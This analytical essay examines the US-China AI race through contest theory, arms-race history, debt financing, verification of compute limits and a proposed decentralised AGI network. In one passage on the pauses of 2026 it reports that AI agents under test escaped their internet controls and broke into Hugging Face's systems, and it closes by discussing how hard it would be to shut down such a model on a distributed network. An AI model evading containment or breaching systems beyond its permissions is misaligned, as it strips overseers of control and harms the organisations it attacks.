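The absence of such language is weak evidence, because a plan for spreading AI through factories is an unlikely place to announce a bid for superintelligence. The government's actions are better evidence. According to Transformer, it has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would need. And when Washington allowed sales of the H200 to China, Beijing required its companies to get approval before buying. Graylin wrote in the spring of 2026 that, based on remarks from the US commerce secretary, Nvidia had not sold any there. A government sprinting to AGI would buy every good chip it could get, while one in a contest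 lasting decades might refuse them to protect its own chip industry. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Beijing does not expect a short race, though it may still strongly want to lead in the end.

Those who think Beijing does seek the frontier can also point to Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu described it as a step towards superintelligence. Graylin, who thinks Americans exaggerate the state's role, accepts that it can direct these companies when it sees a critical national interest. The state has already pushed some of the leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the party would eventually take AGI seriously, and if he is right, today's plans are a poor guide to what it will do in 2028.

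On balance, China seems to want to be at the frontier but does not act as if the first country to get there takes everything. If so, the two countries face different payoffs. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the United States and 50 to China, with the other numbers unchanged. Going all-in then brings China a gain of 20 and an expected loss of 24, so its dominant strategy is prudence, while the dominant strategy for the United States is still all-in. The United States would therefore race even though China held back.

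### Who gains from the story of a race

Transformer argues that American companies have promoted the race because it helps them. The article draws on a forthcoming paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind China. A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

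This is convincing evidence that the story is useful to companies, but a useful story can still be true. The companies also want different things from it. Anthropic uses the rivalry to argue for export controls, and Nvidia uses it to argue against them. Those that now support a slowdown would presumably lose some sales from one. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder also paid for research groups that shaped Biden's policy on China.)

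Kahl also objects that there is no single finish line, because the countries compete separately over the best models, computing power, global standards and the use of AI in robots and factories, and a lead in one does not bring a lead in the others. He expects what he calls an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity, in which each country is ahead in part of the field. Neither country would then take most of the gains, unless one of the contests decided the rest. People who expect AGI think the contest over models will, since a sufficiently capable AI could also design better robots and chips.

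Facts seem to do little to settle the dispute. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained it on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. American officials concluded from R1's success that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media concluded that the blockade had failed and that China should rely on itself. R1 had also needed much less computing power than people expected, which might have been a reason to build fewer data centres, but American officials called for building them faster. Liu and Widder describe a circle in which people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the spending and restrictions as proof of the race.

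The public discussions were more practical. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. These are enthusiasts on two websites, so their views can't be taken as public opinion in either country.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it could be self-fulfilling. If he is right, Goertzel could still be correct about why both governments would overinvest, but they would be competing for a prize that did not exist. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the opening line of the American plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

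### The missile gap

The United States has raced against an exaggerated rival before. In late 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the Soviet launch sites, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead.

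The United States kept building anyway, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. That year Robert McNamara, secretary of defence since 1961, said that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. But he had known within months of taking office that there was no missile gap. By then the air force, Congress and the manufacturers all expected the missiles, so correcting the mistake did not undo the commitments it had helped to create. The Soviet Union meanwhile began a large build-up of its own, and a real arms race followed.

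The basic Tullock contest shows roughly what such a mistake costs. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, the United States did best to stake about 11 against a Chinese stake of 1.6. If it wrongly believed that China was staking 25, it would stake 25 as well. Its chance of winning would rise only from 87% to 94%, so it would spend 14 more to gain less than 7 in expected winnings. Mistaking a weak rival for an equal is the most expensive mistake, because the best stake against a still stronger rival is smaller.

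People with something to sell have made claims of this kind about AI. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Wang told members of Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have been counting military programmes, but in 2026 the largest American companies are spending much more than the largest Chinese ones.

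Chinese AI is easier to inspect than Soviet missiles were, since anyone can download many of the best models and test them, so an exaggerated estimate should not last four years. Computing power and unreleased models are harder to check. Estimates can also be too low, and many Americans underestimated Chinese labs until R1 appeared.

### The perceptual dilemma

Besides misjudging a rival's weapons, as in the missile gap, a country can misjudge what the rival wants. In papers published in the 1980s and 1990s, the psychologist Scott Plous argued that this happened in the nuclear arms race, which he called a "perceptual dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In his account, each superpower most wanted mutual disarmament and most feared disarming alone, but believed that the other most wanted to arm alone. His evidence included a survey of US senators and the public statements of leaders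 on both sides. The statements are weaker evidence than the survey, because even a government that wants to arm will claim to want peace.

The stag hunt from the earlier game, in which joint restraint brings each country an extra 20, can illustrate this.

| | Both prudent | All-in alone | Prudent alone | Both all-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's real payoffs | 70 | 66 | 10 | 26 |
| The payoffs it thinks its rival has | 50 | 66 | 10 | 26 |

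Each country would hold back if it expected the other to do so. But each thinks the other is in a prisoner's dilemma and will go all-in whatever happens, so both go all-in. Each gets 26 when it could have had 70, and takes the other's spending as proof that its belief was correct.

A perceptual dilemma looks like a prisoner's dilemma from outside, but it needs different remedies. Better information does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, so the two countries have to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties for racing or with inspections that let each side retaliate quickly. In a perceptual dilemma, the payoffs are already good enough, and each country only has to learn what the other wants. Threats can do harm here, because they seem to confirm the rival's belief that it faces an aggressor.

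In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to correct such beliefs. One side announces a small concession, carries it out where the other can see it, and invites a similar step in return. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over the race, and one country holds back for the first tenth of it while its rival goes all-in. The country loses a tenth of the difference between 26 and 10, or 1.6. If the rival then holds back as well for the rest of the race, the country gains nine-tenths of 44, or about 40. The concession is worth making if the rival's chance of responding is more than 4%.

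A country that wanted to race alone could make the same gesture and then go all-in once its rival had relaxed, so the steps have to stay small until both sides have taken several. The calculation also assumes that a country can fall behind for a tenth of the race and still catch up. That seems reasonable today, when the lag is several months and the follower learns from the leader. It would stop being reasonable if AI began to speed up its own development, because even the first small concession might then lose the race.

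Nobody has shown that the AI race is a perceptual dilemma. No researcher can send questionnaires to the Politburo, as Plous did to senators, and data centres don't reveal a government's motives, because one that wants to dominate builds the same ones as one that fears being dominated. Graylin suspects that the race is a stag hunt in commercial AI and a prisoner's dilemma in national security. If so, reassurance could help the two countries spend less on commercial AI, but they would need inspections and penalties to limit military AI, which runs on the same chips.

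## Who can act on advice to stake less

Inspections and penalties help only if somebody has the power to reduce a country's stake. Goertzel doubts that anybody does, since he thinks the people who receive advice like Marcus's are not free to take it. That could mean that nobody controls the country's total stake, that a firm or government could cut its own stake but would be worse off, or that the people in charge could cut but prefer not to.

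A prisoner's dilemma supports only the claim that a country would lose too much by staking less. Each country in the game can always choose prudence, and calling that choice dominated means that the country will do worse by making it. The claim that nobody is in charge rests instead on Goertzel's point that no one manages the firms' combined bet, which would be true even if China had no AI industry. Leaders who would rather not cut their stake are able to follow the advice but disagree with it.

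The remedies differ too. If nobody manages a country's total stake in AI, the country can give a regulator that job. If the country would lose too much by restraint, somebody has to reduce that loss. If leaders are unwilling to stake less, their critics have to persuade them or voters have to replace them.

### What firms, lenders and governments could change

A firm controls its own stake but barely affects the total. In the earlier example of ten equal firms, five in each country, each stakes 9, for a total of 90. If one American firm drops out, it gives up an expected gain of just 1, but the other nine raise their stakes to almost 10 each, and the total falls only to 89. Real firms have also signed contracts that they can't easily leave, such as Alphabet's purchase commitments. They have more freedom over how they pay. A firm can sell shares instead of bonds, as Alibaba did, or insist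 on leases that it can end early.

Lenders have more freedom because they are not in the race. A pension fund that turns down a data-centre loan gives up only some interest. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) reports that the big cloud companies have issued more than $350 billion of bonds this year and that investors are demanding higher interest rates. That figure is well above the $218 billion for the four largest firms and Oracle, so it presumably covers more borrowers or more kinds of debt. If rates on these bonds keep rising, some data centres will no longer be worth building, whatever the US government thinks about China.

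Lenders may still lend too much if they expect a rescue. The government could announce that it won't rescue them, but few lenders who think AI is too strategic to fail would believe it. A more credible step would be to require insurers and pension funds to hold more capital against AI loans and to publish how much they have lent.

People who live near data centres have already reduced the stake a little. According to García Herrero, local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That is nearly a fifth of what the four largest firms expect to invest this year, though some delayed projects will go ahead and the spending would have been spread over several years. Roughly two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centres, for reasons that have nothing to do with the race, such as electricity bills.

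The American government has the most power over the total, through bank rules, permits, taxes and loan guarantees. In the example with ten firms, it could more than double the country's expected gain by restraining rivalry among American firms, without any concession from China. President Trump doesn't want to restrain them. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that China wanted to stop American progress and that the United States was at least a year ahead.

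A leader caught in a prisoner's dilemma would want both countries to slow down, and would race only because he expected the other to keep going. Trump instead describes a slowdown as something China wants and the American lead as something to keep, which sounds more like he is unwilling to slow down than unable to. If he is right about the lead, the United States can also spend less at lower risk, because a country with a weak rival needs a smaller stake. His public position may be partly a negotiating tactic, and it isn't fixed. In November he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

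Liu and Widder describe officials who use claims of a race to justify spending. Their account suggests that officials who are unwilling to stake less can seem unable to. An official who says that China leaves his country no choice should be able to say what he would do if China verifiably cut its stake. If he would still go all-in, either going all-in is the dominant strategy for his country or he wants the spending for other reasons.

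China's government can direct state banks and decide which foreign chips companies buy, so it probably has more direct control over the country's stake in AI than the US government has over its own. But China already stakes much less, so its leaders would mainly have to promise not to catch up, which may be harder to accept than cutting back while ahead. David Sacks claims that China has "already rejected" slowing down (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). In the same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, called for the two countries to build up a dialogue on AI.

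Together, the two governments could set limits that neither would accept alone. Goertzel sees a further obstacle because lenders have priced their loans on the assumption that the race will continue. A truce could set off a crisis by reducing the growth that is supposed to repay those loans. This is a reason to cut gradually, starting with new borrowing, rather than halt half-built data centres.

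### Advice that survives a dominant strategy

| Advice | Example | Who can follow it | Does it help if all-in is dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut alone | Build fewer data centres | A firm or a government | No, except where domestic rivalry causes the excess |
| Limit the damage | Sell shares instead of borrowing | Firms, lenders and governments | Yes, if it costs little speed |
| Change the payoffs | Penalise a rival that goes all-in | Governments | Yes, if the change is large enough |
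| Cut together | Cap computing power in both countries | Both governments | Yes, if each can catch the other cheating |

In the first two-by-two game, a country that decides on its own to cut its stake loses 16 whatever its rival does. Marcus's advice therefore fails in that game if it means spending much less on AI, but not if it means borrowing less for AI.

Suppose a country goes all-in but raises more of the money from shareholders, who can absorb a loss, and this cuts its chance of a crisis from 30% to 10% and its expected loss from 24 to 8. Against either kind of rival, the country gains as long as raising money more slowly reduces its chance of winning by less than 16 percentage points. If both countries do this without losing speed, each gets 42 instead of 26. The change also makes going all-in more attractive, so the race becomes less harmful but harder to stop. If a country could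 pay for everything with money it could afford to lose, its stake would be prudent by definition, however large it was.

Allies could also share the cost. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, suggests this, along with building data centres abroad, as a hedge against an AI bubble if the United States sprints towards AGI. An ally that pays a fifth of the cost would bear a fifth of any loss. Webster warns that this hedge could also give Chinese companies access to advanced chips. He prefers a pace that the country can raise or lower as it learns more, partly because a country that stakes too little may later have to spend even more to catch up. That flexibility is valuable, but firms lose some of it each time they sign a long contract.

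Research on several approaches to AI protects against another kind of failure. Suppose a country's main approach has a 60% chance of working. The country moves a tenth of its budget to an unrelated approach with a 20% chance, which reduces the main one's chance to 58%. The chance that at least one works is now 66%. However, the second approach helps repay loans due in 2028–2030 only if it is earning money by then.

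Governments can also try to change the payoffs. In the first example, a penalty of more than 16 for going all-in would make prudence dominant. Salib proposes threatening a penalty of this kind, trade restrictions, though they also hurt the country that imposes them. Each country could instead promise to share its gains if it wins, since halving the gap between winning and losing would also make prudence dominant.

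The winner may break such a promise, and by then nobody may be able to punish the winner. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) recommends that states set up ways to tie what each gets after AGI to how it behaved beforehand, and do so while they can still punish each other. For instance, the two countries could leave assets with a neutral party, which either would forfeit by cheating. But it is hard to imagine a deposit large enough to deter a government that expects AGI to decide everything.

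### Battleships and missile defence

In the naval race between Britain and Germany, one country cut back without an agreement. Germany began building a battle fleet to rival Britain's in 1898. The cost jumped after 1906, when Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship powerful enough to make all earlier ones obsolete. From 1908 Germany started four large warships a year, and Britain responded with eight in its 1909 programme. Germany paid for much of its fleet by borrowing. When Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow tried to introduce an inheritance tax in 1909, parliament rejected it and he resigned.

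Three years later Germany slowed to two or three large ships a year. Its generals worried about France and Russia and wanted the money for soldiers. Naval spending fell from more than half the size of the army's budget in 1911 to about a third in 1913. Diplomacy did not cause the slowdown. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to negotiate, but Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war and Britain refused.

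So Germany, a great power, was free to stake less in the middle of an arms race. Part of the pressure to do so came from people who cared more about taxes or the army than about battleships, much as bond investors and neighbours of data centres now have concerns other than China. The case is less encouraging because Germany was losing the race. Britain, which was ahead and could raise taxes more easily, never had to stop, and the United States is in Britain's position today. Germany also moved the money into a more dangerous race on land, and by August 1914 Germany and Britain were at war.

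The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows that two rivals can agree to cap one type of spending. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow in May 1972. It allowed each country to defend two sites against missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 the two countries reduced the limit to one site. The United States shut its only site in 1976. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

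Several things made this agreement easier than one on AI would be. Missile defences needed enormous radars that took years to build and that satellites could photograph. An attacker could overwhelm the defences by adding warheads, usually for less than the defences cost, so a country that cheated would have gained little. Few people in either government thought a lead in missile defence would decide the Cold War. The treaty did not cover offensive missiles, however, and both countries went on adding warheads to them. A cap on data centres could likewise push money into chip design or into software that needs less computing power.

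### The pauses and talks of 2026

AI companies showed in 2026 that they could stop some of their work while rivals continued. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused training of its latest models again in September. Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

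These pauses addressed safety rather than spending. OpenAI presumably still had to pay for the computing power it had contracted for, and the four largest American firms made about $207 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter. Pausing training can even increase the financial risk, because it delays revenue while debts still come due.

In September Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic will admit evaluators alone but wants other companies to join it before it slows down, as Goertzel would expect.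 This is good evidence that leading firms see a disadvantage in cutting back alone, even though their closest rivals are American.

The White House has since shown that it can get these firms to act together. In December, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to a timetable for carrying out an accord on AI safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each is to hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January, each aims to have an independent board committee review whether it is complying. The published milestones don't cover debt or investment, but an auditor and a board committee could also monitor a firm's financial exposure if the government asked.

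Progress between the two governments has been slower. At the September summit in Washington, they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Officials had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as described in Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, published in his newsletter Sinocism. In November of that year, the two presidents affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

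Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond the promise about nuclear weapons but is vaguer. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Xi called, in more general terms, for AI to remain under human control, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*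 (2026).

The Shenzhen meeting therefore added a verbal understanding about weapons but nothing about how much either country spends. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

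The incident channel could still become useful in a financial crisis. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether a market crash would count as an incident. Bishop's proposal, which he drafted with an OpenAI model, puts financial stability on the agenda of a permanent dialogue. He seems to mean the risk that AI disrupts markets rather than the risk that countries borrow too much to build it, but the same officials could discuss both.

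### What it would take to verify a limit

An agreement to cut together lasts only if each country can find out whether the other is keeping it. The earlier threshold for restraint in the repeated game, a weight of 0.4 on the next round, assumed that a country notices at once when its rival goes all-in. Suppose instead that it catches a cheat with probability m in each round, and that the cheat gains an extra 16 every round until then. The weight δ then has to satisfy

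δ ≥ 16/(16 + 24m)

The last column of the table assumes that each country also discounts the next round by 10% and that AGI ends the race.

| Chance of catching a cheat each round | Weight needed on the next round | Restraint can hold if AGI's chance of arriving each round is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 56% |
| 50% | 0.57 | 37% |
| 25% | 0.73 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.87 | 3% |

Good inspection matters most when both countries think AGI is near, but there is also less time left to punish a cheat. Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon of RAND reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry and then, until AGI arrives, repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. They find that fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but only the risk of detection deters a state that only wants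 to be first. They also find that a government can't prove to a rival that it is complying if it can't see what its own companies are doing.

A limit on AI investment would be hard to check. Companies' accounts don't separate spending on AI from spending on other cloud computing, and some of the largest commitments don't appear as debt. Private companies and Chinese local governments publish even less. The United States and China would also have to agree on prices, since computing costs more with Chinese chips.

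Computing power is easier to count, because large data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space, and only a few factories make advanced chips. Inspectors could track the chips from the factory to a registered data centre and then check that they were still there. The register would have to include data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies have rented much of their computing power. RAND recommends registries of this kind, along with licences, audits and chips whose past use can be verified without revealing a company's secrets. The limit would also have to be tightened regularly, because better software lets the same chips do more.

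Sacks told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". That is too sweeping for data centres but fair for algorithms, which a small team can improve in secret. Martin and Kelly think independent auditors could check limits on frontier development. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact that wouldn't depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. These proposals are about dangerous AI, so a country could keep to all of them while borrowing recklessly.

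A limit on debt would fit Goertzel's problem more closely, and it needs much less verification. Each government already supervises its own lenders, and each has a selfish reason to prevent a crisis at home. If borrowing less slows the country only a little, its government can impose the limit without knowing what its rival does.

Limits on computing power would affect the two countries unequally. A freeze at current levels would leave the United States far ahead, and an equal cap near China's level would make only the United States cut. The Global Times opinion article *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* warns that Washington could use the language of arms control to make its lead permanent. In Tullock's basic contest, both countries could halve their stakes and keep the same chances of winning. Both would save money, but China would be agreeing to stay behind.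 To get China's consent, the United States might have to relax its chip controls or share some technology, but Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up".

### A network that neither country owns

Goertzel proposes running AGI on a decentralised network of computers in many countries, which wouldn't require either government to agree to anything. Contributors would mostly use older chips and would earn digital tokens whose value depended on demand for the network. The network would have no loans to repay, so if demand fell, it would shrink instead of defaulting. Goertzel is building his own system, called Hyperon.

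If the network were slightly ahead of the big companies, he argues, neither country could win by outspending the other, because the best AI would belong to neither. In the two-by-two game, the prize would shrink, and once it was worth less than 60, going all-in would no longer be the dominant strategy. Programmers and owners of spare computers could act on this advice to change the payoffs, so no one would have to persuade governments.

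Goertzel assumes that the network is ahead in order to explore what would follow, and nearly all his conclusions depend on that assumption. American companies control most of the world's computing power for AI, so a network of older chips would need much better methods to make up the difference. If it published those methods, the companies could run them on more and faster chips. A country with more computing power might then still get more out of AGI than its rival, and the race to build data centres would go on.

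Goertzel expects the two states to compete for influence over the network instead, for example by buying tokens or hiring its developers, and he thinks this would be far cheaper. But in contest theory, spending depends on how much the prize is worth and how much spending improves the chance of winning it. If controlling the network meant controlling AGI, the two countries would have as much reason to overspend on tokens as they now have on chips.

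The financing isn't as safe as Goertzel suggests, either. The network might owe nothing, but people could still borrow to buy its tokens or the computers that earn them, and a fall in the price would hurt them as falling shares hurt Aschenbrenner's fund. The network would also hurt existing lenders. In Goertzel's scenario for AGI in 2035, competition from it deepens the big AI companies' shortfall and delays the year their revenue catches up with their obligations from about 2032 to 2033. His remedy would therefore make the coming crisis worse before it made later ones less likely.

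He also concedes that Washington and Beijing might attack the network together. They could pressure its developers, the exchanges where people turn tokens into ordinary money, and the factories that make its chips. The two governments might have good reasons for this as well as selfish ones. OpenAI could pause its training after the July attack because it owned the computers or had contracts for them. If a model on Goertzel's network carried out a similar attack, its developers would have to persuade thousands of strangers in different countries to switch off their machines.
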